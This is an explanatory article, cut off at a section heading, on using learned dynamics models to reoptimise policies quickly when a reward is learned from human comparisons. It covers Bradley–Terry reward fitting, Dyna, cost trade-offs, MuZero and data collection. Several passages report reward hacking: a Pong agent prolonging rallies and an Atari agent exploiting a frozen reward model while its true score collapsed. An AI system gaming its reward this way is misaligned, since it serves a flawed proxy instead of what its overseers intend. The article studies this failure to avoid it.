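# Using a dynamics model to optimise policies quickly under a learned reward

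## Learned rewards, dynamics models and planners

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns, largely by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In the textbook setting, a designer writes the reward as a formula. This is hard to do for many tasks, and a common alternative is to learn the reward from people's comparisons of examples of behaviour. A neural network learns to predict these judgements, and the agent learns to maximise the network's score. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is best known for training large language models but is also used for robots and games.

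The learned reward changes whenever new judgements arrive, and the agent must then optimise its policy again. On a physical machine this can take hours, and some of the behaviour the agent tries may cause damage. Model-based reinforcement learning optimises the policy in a predictive model of the environment. The agent still collects data and acts in the real environment.

### States, actions and returns

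A robot arm might have to bring its gripper to the handle of a cup without hitting the cup. Twenty times a second, its controller reads the *state* s, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and speed of the cup, and sends an *action* a, a set of motor torques. The arm moves, and perhaps the cup does too, which produces a new state s′. This step is a *transition*, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. A *reward* r(s, a) scores the step. A designer might give 10 points for touching the handle and deduct 50 for tipping the cup.

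A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory* τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the *return* of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, touching the handle is worth 8.2 points after 20 steps and 3.7 after 100, so a policy that takes longer to reach it scores lower. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which here is 100 steps, or five seconds of movement. The agent's goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

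A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a distribution d₀ over starting states and the discount factor. The name refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A single camera image of the cup would break that assumption, because it shows the cup's position but not how fast it is sliding. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such problems as partially observed, so the agent has to work out a state from its history of observations.

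The probability of a trajectory is a product of these pieces:

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The agent controls π, and the physics of the arm and the cup fixes T. The whole approach depends on the reward being absent from the product. A new reward changes how good each trajectory is, but a given torque still moves the arm as before. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning with inaccurate models, calls an MDP without its reward function an *environment* and an MDP without its transition probabilities a *task*. When people revise their feedback, the task changes but the environment does not, so whatever the agent has learned about T remains usable.

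### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The designer's 10 and 50 points are guesses. People can see when a movement is too jerky or comes too close to the cup, but they would struggle to write a formula for either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also call the clips equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers discarded the pair.

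A *reward model* r̂(s, a), usually a neural network, has to account for those answers. (The hat marks an estimate.) Write R̂(σ) for the sum of predicted rewards over a clip σ. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R̂(σ₁) / (exp R̂(σ₁) + exp R̂(σ₂))

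Suppose the gripper approaches the handle from the side in the first clip, which has a predicted return of 2. In the second clip, it arrives sooner but brushes the rim of the cup, and the predicted return is 1. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs:

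loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ preferred to σ₁) ]

The weights μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person prefers the first clip, 0 and 1 if they prefer the second, and one half each for a tie. If the person prefers the careful approach, this pair adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss. If they prefer the quick one, it adds −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training shifts the predicted rewards much further.

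The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%.

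A reward model that fits the comparisons well can still be a poor objective. The loss measures how well r̂ ranks pairs of clips, whereas the agent maximises r̂, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips had covered only part of what mattered for the reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains, which means that r̂ keeps changing and the policy has to adapt to it.

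### Learning with and without a dynamics model

A *model-free* method keeps up through more *environment interaction*, meaning more steps in the real environment or a simulator of it. The arm tries a movement, r̂ scores it, the learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the arm tries again. Christiano and colleagues used this approach with simulated robots and Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, so nearly all of the interaction went into optimising the policy.

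A *model-based* method optimises against a *dynamics model* T̂(s′ | s, a), which predicts the next state, or a distribution over next states, from the current state and action. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the dynamics. For example, the agent can use the model to try many different movements from the instant before a robot arm tips a cup, whereas a real arm cannot return to that instant. A trajectory that the model generates is called an *imagined rollout*.

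People can write a dynamics model by hand. The rules of Go, for example, are a perfect model of the game, and the game-playing program AlphaZero uses them to plan. For the arm, an engineer would program a physics simulator with the masses of the links, the friction in the joints and the contact between gripper and cup.

The alternative is to learn T̂ from recorded transitions (s, a, s′), which is ordinary supervised learning. In a small problem with a finite list of states, it amounts to counting:

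T̂(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed a in s) / (times the agent took a in s)

If a particular nudge tipped the cup 3 times out of 20, the model gives tipping a probability of 0.15. A table of these probabilities grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a neural network replaces it for anything like a real arm. The network then has to generalise to states not in its data.

Moerland and colleagues remark that methods with a known model can ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited data. That is true of Go but less true of the simulated arm, whose friction coefficients are estimates. When a controller works in simulation but fails on the hardware, roboticists call the problem the sim-to-real gap. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats that gap as the same failure that affects learned models. A hand-written simulator removes the need to collect transitions, but someone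 still has to check its accuracy.

The term *world model* usually means a learned dynamics model, often one that works on images or on a compressed internal state. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow sense, common in reinforcement learning, of a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor, and a broad sense that includes general-purpose simulators.

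Bundling the reward into the model makes sense when the environment supplies the reward. Moerland and colleagues consider the reward usually easier to learn than the dynamics, since it is one extra number to predict. With human feedback, however, each label takes a person's time, and *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) counts such labels among the reward samples that typically take more resources to collect than dynamics samples. That is a good reason to keep r̂ and T̂ separate, each with its own data, so that one can change without the other.

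An agent with a learned dynamics model T̂ and a learned reward r̂ can use them when choosing an action or beforehand. In *decision-time planning*, a *planner* searches over action sequences from the current state, using T̂ to predict where each one leads and r̂ to score it, and picks the first action of the best one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which runs a tree search through a learned model at every step. In *background planning*, the agent trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then acts from the policy alone. Timor and colleagues call this training in imagination and cite Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 as recent examples.

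When the reward keeps changing, a decision-time planner can use a new r̂ on its very next step, but the arm's controller must complete a search twenty times a second. A trained policy responds almost at once, but it needs further training in imagination after every change of reward. Evidence on which works better is mixed. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two styles in domains that require fast responses. Background planning performed better when both were in their classical forms, but in their modern forms decision-time planning did as well or better, including in transfer learning, where an agent carries over what it has learned to a new task.

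### Dyna

*Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) is the standard reference for learning from imagined transitions. It presents Dyna, an architecture that alternates between real and hypothetical experience. In a real step, the agent acts in the world and uses the outcome to update its world model. In a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action and uses the model to predict the outcome. The agent applies the same learning rule to both kinds of experience.

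In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton trained an agent to find its way through a maze on a 6 by 9 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. He gave the agent 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps in its model for each real step and averaged the results over 100 runs. With 100 hypothetical steps, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it improved far more slowly. The first time either agent reaches the goal, it learns only about the last move before it. Each further trip adds one more move to the policy of an agent without a model, while an agent with a model can work backwards from the goal using hypothetical steps. Halfway through its second trip, the agent with a model already had a policy for much of the maze.

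Sutton then changed the maze, which left the agents' world models out of date. All the agents used 10 hypothetical steps per real one. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, one version of Dyna earned almost no reward from then on, while two others found the new route after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut and left the old path in place, only an agent with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found it. The other agents' models did not contain the shortcut, so more hypothetical steps could not have revealed it.

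### The full loop and where errors enter

With a learned reward added, the procedure for the robot arm runs as follows.

1. Collect transitions. The arm moves, at first perhaps at random or under an operator's control, and the controller stores what happened.
2. Fit the dynamics model T̂ to the stored transitions.
3. Collect feedback. People compare pairs of clips.
4. Fit the reward model r̂ to their answers.
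5. Optimise. A planner searches for good action sequences, or a policy trains on imagined rollouts, with T̂ supplying the states and r̂ the scores.
6. Act. The arm carries out the result, which yields new transitions and new clips.
7. Repeat.

Collecting transitions and acting take the robot's time and giving feedback takes people's time, but optimising the policy takes only computation. If new comparisons change r̂, the agent can immediately optimise again with its existing T̂, provided the new behaviour stays in states where T̂ is accurate.

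Fitting the dynamics model T̂ and the reward model r̂ introduces errors in both. Optimisation raises the expected return under T̂ and r̂, but people care about the return under the true dynamics T and the reward they have in mind. Timor and colleagues measure the two errors separately, in a setting where each action has one definite outcome. The dynamics error is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted next state and the actual one. The reward error is the largest gap between the predicted reward and the true one.

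A reward error assigns the wrong reward to a state in the rollout, while a dynamics error puts the imagined arm in the wrong position, and the next prediction starts from there. If T̂ places the gripper one millimetre too far left at every step and the errors simply add up, its predicted position is two centimetres off after 20 steps, enough to knock over the cup.

*Model exploitation* occurs when optimisation finds behaviour that scores well because the dynamics model is wrong, but does worse in the real environment. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly, but that the people who gave the feedback would not want.

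Model exploitation occurs when, for example, a plan sends the gripper through the rim of the cup because T̂ has no data on that kind of contact. If a policy instead leaves the gripper hovering beside the handle because clips of hovering happened to be preferred in comparisons, that is reward hacking. The predicted return is high in both cases. More transitions can correct the model exploitation but not the reward hacking, which needs more comparisons.

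## Deciding whether policy optimisation is the bottleneck

A dynamics model speeds up only the optimisation step of this loop. If people spend two weeks labelling clips and the policy then trains overnight in a simulator, even a perfect dynamics model saves at most one night. A team should therefore find out where its time and money go before building a dynamics model.

### Why a learned reward makes optimisation recur

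Each round of optimisation changes what people need to judge. Suppose new labels raise r̂ for approaching the cup from the side. The arm's new policy then visits states that no labelled clip contains, such as the gripper sliding along the table next to the handle, where r̂ can only extrapolate. People label clips of the new behaviour, r̂ changes again, and the policy is out of date.

The Pong agents showed the risk of collecting all the labels at the start, but stopping label collection later can also fail. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and used it to train an agent from scratch. The agent's score under the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed. Nobody was giving new feedback, so nothing corrected the flaws the agent had found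 in the reward model.

Labels help little when they cover states that the current policy no longer visits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a flat square to a goal. They chose clips for labelling in two common ways, at random and by how much an *ensemble* (several reward models trained on the same task) disagreed about them. Both methods mostly picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much better when the clips came from its own recent movements. In simulated walking tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the agent's whole history.

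The updates need not be equally large. For their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy, then gradually reduced the labelling rate, which had halved after two million steps. Each time r̂ changed, the policy continued training from its current state. One "optimisation" can therefore be a short adjustment, which takes far less training than starting from scratch.

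### Adding up the cost

The total cost of a project has three parts:

total cost = labelling + dynamics data and model training + (number of reward updates × cost of one optimisation)

The middle term is zero without a dynamics model. Building one increases that term to make each optimisation faster.

In an invented example, a robot arm runs at 50 steps a second, its reward changes 20 times, and each change requires 500,000 steps of practice. The team could instead collect 100,000 steps, train a dynamics model on them for 2 hours, and then need 5 minutes of computation per reward update.

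| Invented example, in hours | On the robot | In a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics data | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model training | 0 | 2.0 |
| Twenty optimisations | 55.6 | 1.7 |
| Total without labelling | 55.6 | 4.2 |
| Total with 10 hours of labelling | 65.6 | 14.2 |

The model makes the project 13 times faster if labelling takes no time, but only 4.6 times faster if labelling takes 10 hours. Even if the model and every optimisation took no time, those 10 hours would limit the speedup to a factor of 6.6.

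A dynamics model is worth building when

number of reward updates × saving per update > dynamics data and model training

Here the model takes 2.6 hours to build and saves 2.7 hours per update, so it saves time overall from the first update. This result generously assumes that a model fitted once stays accurate under 20 different rewards. If every update also needed 20,000 fresh robot steps and 15 minutes of retraining, the total without labelling would rise from 4.2 to 11.4 hours, and the 13-fold gain would shrink to about 5-fold.

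The sum treats an hour of a person's time as equal to an hour of the robot's, so a team may prefer to convert everything to money. The sum also equals elapsed time only if the stages run one after another. Christiano and colleagues ran the agent, the labelling and the reward training in parallel, which makes elapsed time shorter than the sum.

The time taken by one optimisation also needs to be split into parts. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on fast robot learning, divides it into environment interaction (running the environment and storing the results) and algorithm update (running the policy and adjusting its parameters). A dynamics model replaces only the interaction. If interaction takes a share p of the time and the model makes it s times faster, the whole optimisation becomes 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times faster. If p is one half, no model can make the optimisation more than twice as fast.

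### What dominated in 2017 and what dominates now

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took people between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Training an Atari agent for 50 million steps took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25, while five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as feedback. A dynamics model would also have helped little, because it could have saved at most $25 of the $61 total.

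The simulator's speed explains that result. The Atari clips played at 15 steps a second. At that speed, a single machine would need 926 hours of interaction, or nearly 39 days, to run 50 million steps, which is about 185 times as long as the labelling took.

Physical equipment imposes this kind of limit. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), agents trained on the Atari game Breakout for 10 million steps each. This took 0.3 days in simulation, but 8.2 and 19.1 days in two set-ups with real-world components, because the game's frame rate, the camera and the 116-millisecond key presses limited the speed.

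In other robot projects, the main bottleneck is people's time. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports how long it took to teach a robot to open a drawer. Recording 200 demonstrations took about two working days. Building a simulator took about one day, and three other tasks then used the same set-up. The reinforcement learning ran unattended for 9.4 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), so speeding it up would have saved a night of computing but no staff time.

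With large policies, computation takes up a larger share of training time. A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In *ROAD-VLA* (2026), training one for 850,000 steps with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, took 25.4 hours on one GPU with 64 simulated environments running in parallel. The paper's own method took 40.8 hours for the same number of steps. The extra time, about 15 hours, all went on the policy update, so a dynamics model would not have reduced it.

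For language models, generating text usually takes the largest share of reinforcement learning time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generating responses took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. Its own measurements were 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for longer ones. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, and all the other training stages together took 327. Computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over the 150 steps of the first reinforcement learning stage. These rewards came from automatic checks, however, so the figures leave out the human labelling that a learned reward would need.

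### Why plain text generation is different

A language model's training can spend 90% of its time on rollouts and still have no use for a dynamics model. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, describe the usual set-up: the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The transition is then trivial:

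s′ = s followed by a, with probability 1

This dynamics model takes one line to write and is never wrong. The computation goes into running the policy, which has to compute every token, and an imagined rollout would need just as much.

The useful remedies therefore speed up generation. One is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation took 65–72% of each step. On one of the two workloads, speculative decoding made generation 1.77 times faster but the whole step only 1.41 times faster, as the formula above predicts.

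When the language model acts on something outside its own text, starting the environment also takes time. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to fix software inside *containers*, which are isolated environments where it can run code. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the environments 15%. Eliminating the start-up time would make such a step only about 1.2 times faster. When environments failed to respond, which happened about once in ten steps in production, the average step time rose to 513 seconds and start-up took 78% of the rollout time.

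A learned model of the container could avoid these delays, but it would have to predict what arbitrary programs print, which the container computes exactly. Better engineering is easier, and *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) substantially cut preparation time by replacing containers with lighter isolation. The right fix depends on the system. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that lightweight containers spent most of their time on set-up and the agent's actions, while more strongly isolated systems lost more time to starting up.

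Scoring is rarely the bottleneck for coding agents. In *Dockerless* (2026), a rollout took 2,308 seconds on average and evaluating it took 41–180 seconds, even though the slowest evaluator explored the whole code repository before giving a score.

A dynamics model is more useful when the response is slow or unknown and no program can compute it, as with a person who answers after several minutes, a chemical experiment or a robot arm.

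### Remedies without a learned dynamics model

A fast parallel simulator is the most direct alternative to a learned model. It is already a dynamics model, so learning a copy of it adds errors and training time. If a simulator of the invented robot arm ran 10,000 steps a second, the steps for all 20 optimisations would take 17 minutes, while the learned model would still need nearly 4 hours. Policies trained in simulation can also work on real hardware. In *Beyond Imitation*, a policy trained in simulation and on 20 real demonstrations succeeded more often on the real robot than one trained only to imitate 200 demonstrations.

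Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AcceRL* that running many environments in lockstep does not work for physical robots, simulators that are hard to run in parallel, or mixtures of very different tasks. They first let the simulators, policy and training process run without waiting for one another, which raised throughput 2.4-fold over leading synchronous systems. They then added a world model, which let the policy learn from up to 200 times fewer new environment steps on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The factor of 200 excludes the 1,000 recorded trajectories used to pretrain the world model, which count as dynamics data in the cost formula.

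A second alternative is to reuse old experience. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from transitions from earlier policies, which it keeps in a *replay buffer*. When the learned reward r̂ changes, the stored rewards go out of date, but the transitions remain valid, as a dynamics model does. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore recomputes the reward of every stored transition after each change, which takes some computation but no robot time.

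PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone labels a clip. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen:

r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th closest state in the buffer. People then see varied, coherent movement in the first clips instead of random twitching.

With 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent that had the true reward on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling alone significantly improved performance. PEBBLE also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons made by the researchers, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900.

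PEBBLE can considerably weaken the case for a dynamics model. If it cut the hypothetical arm's training from 500,000 steps per update to 50,000, the 20 optimisations would take 5.6 hours on the robot, against 4.2 hours with the dynamics model. With 10 hours of labelling added to both, the dynamics model would save less than a tenth of the total time. But a replay buffer records only the outcomes of actions the arm has taken, so the arm must still try other actions to find out their outcomes.

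A third alternative skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model's policy π to fit the comparisons themselves. If people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x, the loss is

loss = − log σ( β [ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps π close to π₀. The loss uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the predicted return. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The policy generates nothing during training, so training takes about as much compute as ordinary supervised learning. Kausik and colleagues also mention KTO, a related method that needs only a good-or-bad label for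 each response.

The compute savings can be large. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, 327 GPU-hours of training, including a preference optimisation stage, amounted to about a fifth of the GPU-hours used for reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning had a different purpose, which was to train the model to reason on problems with checkable answers. DPO also learns only from the responses that people have compared. If the new policy behaves differently, someone still has to generate examples of its behaviour, which requires moving the arm if the policy controls a robot, and then label them.

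When labelling is the bottleneck, learning the dynamics can help by reducing the number of comparisons the reward network needs to learn what people prefer. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) achieved this by training part of the reward network to predict the next state, using all the agent's transitions, labelled or not. With 50 labels from a simulated teacher, a two-legged walker earned 66% of the return it could earn with the true reward, while PEBBLE alone reached 21% with 50 labels and 74% with 500. The benefit is not guaranteed, since one version of the method failed completely on two manipulation tasks.

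### Four questions to ask first

1. How often will the reward change? Multiply the expected number of updates by the time or money that a model would save on each. If people will revise the reward only once or twice, the saving may not cover the cost of the model.

2. What does a real step cost? The price includes wear, supervision and possible damage as well as time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone, are so costly that an agent must learn to avoid them without ever trying them. It lists model-based reinforcement learning among the possible approaches. In such cases, a dynamics model may be worth building even if it saves no time.

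3. How many tasks share the dynamics? An arm that will pour, stack and wipe has the same joints and motors in every task, so the updates for all three count towards paying for one model. New objects may still require new data.

4. Can the available data teach the model the dynamics? Recordings of careful reaching contain little about what happens when the gripper hits the cup. If the new reward leads the policy towards such contact, the team has to collect more transitions, and the cost of that collection may cancel the saving.

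## Training a dynamics model that a planner can use

The dynamics model needs to give useful predictions when the planner tries actions that nobody has taken before, and if the reward changes. Whether its predictions are useful depends on what it predicts, what data it learns from and the error measure used to train it.

### States, images and latent states

The simplest approach is to train the model to predict the full state, which for the robot arm is the short list of joint and cup readings that its controller receives. A new reward model can score these predictions as long as it uses only those readings. However, someone has to choose the readings and install the sensors, and the model cannot predict a spill if nothing measures how full the cup is.

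Predicting camera images avoids that choice. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes *visual foresight*, in which a network predicts future video frames from the current ones and the robot's actions. Robots gathered the training data unattended and without rewards. A person then set a task by supplying a picture of the goal, or by marking an object and the place where it should go. A planner searched for the actions whose predicted video came closest to that goal. One model could be used for a range of tasks, including putting an apple on a plate, turning a stapler and folding shorts.

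Predicting images takes a lot of computation. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) consider planning at the level of pixels computationally intractable in large problems. Predicting a *latent state* takes less computation. An encoder network compresses the recent images into a short vector, and the dynamics model predicts the next vector. Many of these models must also reconstruct the image from the vector. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that most of the models' capacity then still goes to detail that may be irrelevant, such as the grain of the table.

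The dynamics model's predictions must also be in a form that the reward model r̂ can score. If r̂ was trained on video clips, a latent dynamics model has to decode its predicted vectors into images first. Alternatively, the team can refit r̂ to the latent vectors of the clips that people labelled. Planning is then faster because it skips the decoding, but r̂ needs refitting whenever the encoder changes.

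### Value equivalence and MuZero

A dynamics model can also leave out everything that does not affect how good an action is. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Many planning methods compute it by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces a current estimate v with

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the policy π chooses a, and the model supplies s′. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if both models give the same update for every combination of the two.

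Suppose a nudge slides the cup 10 mm to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the value is 6 in either place. A model that always predicts left is wrong half the time, but it gives the same update as the true dynamics, r + 0.99 × 6. A small network could therefore leave out this randomness and use the capacity for predictions that affect the update more.

Ordinary training maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions, regardless of how the planner will use the model. Grimm and colleagues prove that the resulting model may not be value equivalent, even when the network could represent one that is. They also trained some models for likelihood and others for value equivalence, using data from random actions, and tested the resulting policies in the actual environment. The models trained for value equivalence led to better policies in a four-room maze and a simple catching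 game, especially when the models had little capacity.

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, applies the idea on a large scale. It has three connected networks:

- The representation network turns past observations into a hidden state z.
- The dynamics network takes z and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes z and outputs a value and a policy.

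During training, MuZero runs five recorded actions through its dynamics network and compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from the game and from its own search. Training doesn't require the model's internal state, z, to match the real state. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that searching with this model worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even when each search took 10 seconds instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, with gains levelling off at around 100 simulations per move. The researchers suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate.

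A changing reward undermines value equivalence because new rewards bring new value functions. If people decide that the cup should stand further left, its value might become 8 on the left and 4 on the right. The true average is still 6, but the model that always predicts left now gives 8. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, presents it as an advantage that these models can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task, but with learned rewards, nobody knows in advance what will stay unrelated.

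Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and value functions to the two sets narrows the choice of models until only a perfect one remains. A model that has to work for any reward must therefore predict everything. A compromise is to train the hidden state to predict observations as well. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tried this with MuZero, and the model became slightly more accurate but did not behave very differently. For an agent with a changing reward, the main benefit would be preserving details that a later reward might depend on.

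### Predicting the reward without the dynamics

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* and do not predict states at all. They study AI agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. A single run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would perform and run only the predicted winner. In earlier tests, two large language models picked the better program only 61.5% and 58.8% of the time.

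Lee and colleagues instead trained a model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run. It reads both programs and outputs the probability that each will score higher, without predicting anything about the run. On 12,438 other pairs from the same 26 tasks, it chose correctly 79.4% of the time. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new to it, it managed 71.5%. The researchers then built it into three agents:

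| Agent | Mean time per task, original (s) | With ForeCritic (s) | Mean score, original | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 3,164 | 725 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| ML-Master | 3,711 | 497 | 0.616 | 0.609 |
| ForeAgent | 4,111 | 884 | 0.527 | 0.607 |

The agents became 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average. These averages come from one run on each of ten tasks, and a lower score is better on three of them, so the mean score is a crude summary. The times exclude the program runs that produced the 5,000 training pairs. Accuracy mattered, since a fast selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the mean score of all three agents.

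The theoretical argument concerns accumulated error. Let Q be a candidate's true expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q̂ the estimate from simulating its H stages and scoring the end state. Then

|q̂ − Q| ≤ min(1, H · ε_sim) + ε_eval

Here ε_sim is the largest error in the probability of any event at a single stage, and ε_eval is the largest error in the final scoring. The simulation can err at every stage, so its total error can reach H times ε_sim. With 20 stages and an ε_sim of 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.2 even if the scoring is perfect. The formula then guarantees the right choice between two candidates only if their true values differ by more than 0.4. A direct predictor has a single error term that does not contain H.

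That does not make the direct predictor's error smaller. Learning to predict the outcome of 20 stages directly may be harder than learning each stage, and the formula gives only the worst case for the simulation. Lee and colleagues prove that a simulation computed from the same inputs cannot beat the best possible direct choice, but they note that the proof compares ideal decision rules, not networks of a given size.

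Direct prediction has a more basic drawback when the reward keeps changing. ForeCritic learned to predict one criterion, the test score. If people started to care about something else, it would need new labels and more training, whereas a dynamics model can supply the same imagined rollouts to a new r̂. Direct prediction therefore suits resource-intensive choices when the criterion is stable. Lee and colleagues leave robotics to future work.

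### Data for the actions a planner will try

A planner compares good actions with bad ones, so the dynamics model has to predict failures as well as successes. Suppose its training data contain 1,000 careful approaches to the cup and no collisions. In all of them, the gripper moved forward when commanded to. The model will probably predict the same for a straight path through the rim, and the planner will prefer that path because it is shorter. Ten recorded collisions might improve the plans more than another 1,000 careful approaches.

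*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this gap by comparing the returns that MuZero's model predicted with the true returns in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, the less accurate the model was, which limited how much planning could improve the policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those actions. If the reward changed, however, the policy network would still favour actions that suited the old reward.

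Each source of data covers different ground:

- **Random actions** need no model and no expertise. But random torques mostly make the arm twitch near its starting position, and it rarely reaches the cup.
- **Human trajectories** reach the cup at once, though a skilled operator seldom knocks it over.
- **Exploration for novelty** sends the agent where the model is least certain. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method called PEARL that begins by taking actions to reach the states with the highest predictive variance. On real hardware this needs limits, since the model may be uncertain about a movement precisely because it would break something.
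- **The current planner's own actions** test what the planner believes. If it expects the gripper to pass through the rim, the arm hits the cup, and the collision enters the data.

Data collected by the planner are probably the most useful for the current reward, but a model trained on them may work poorly for other rewards. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, point out that most algorithms collect data close to the best behaviour for one task, so the reward can't be changed freely afterwards. For their own experiments, they recorded an agent at five stages of its training, giving 500 episodes that ranged from random movement to near-optimal behaviour. A team that expects its reward to change could likewise keep its data from early, unskilled behaviour and collect more with the planner after each update.

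### Choosing the loss

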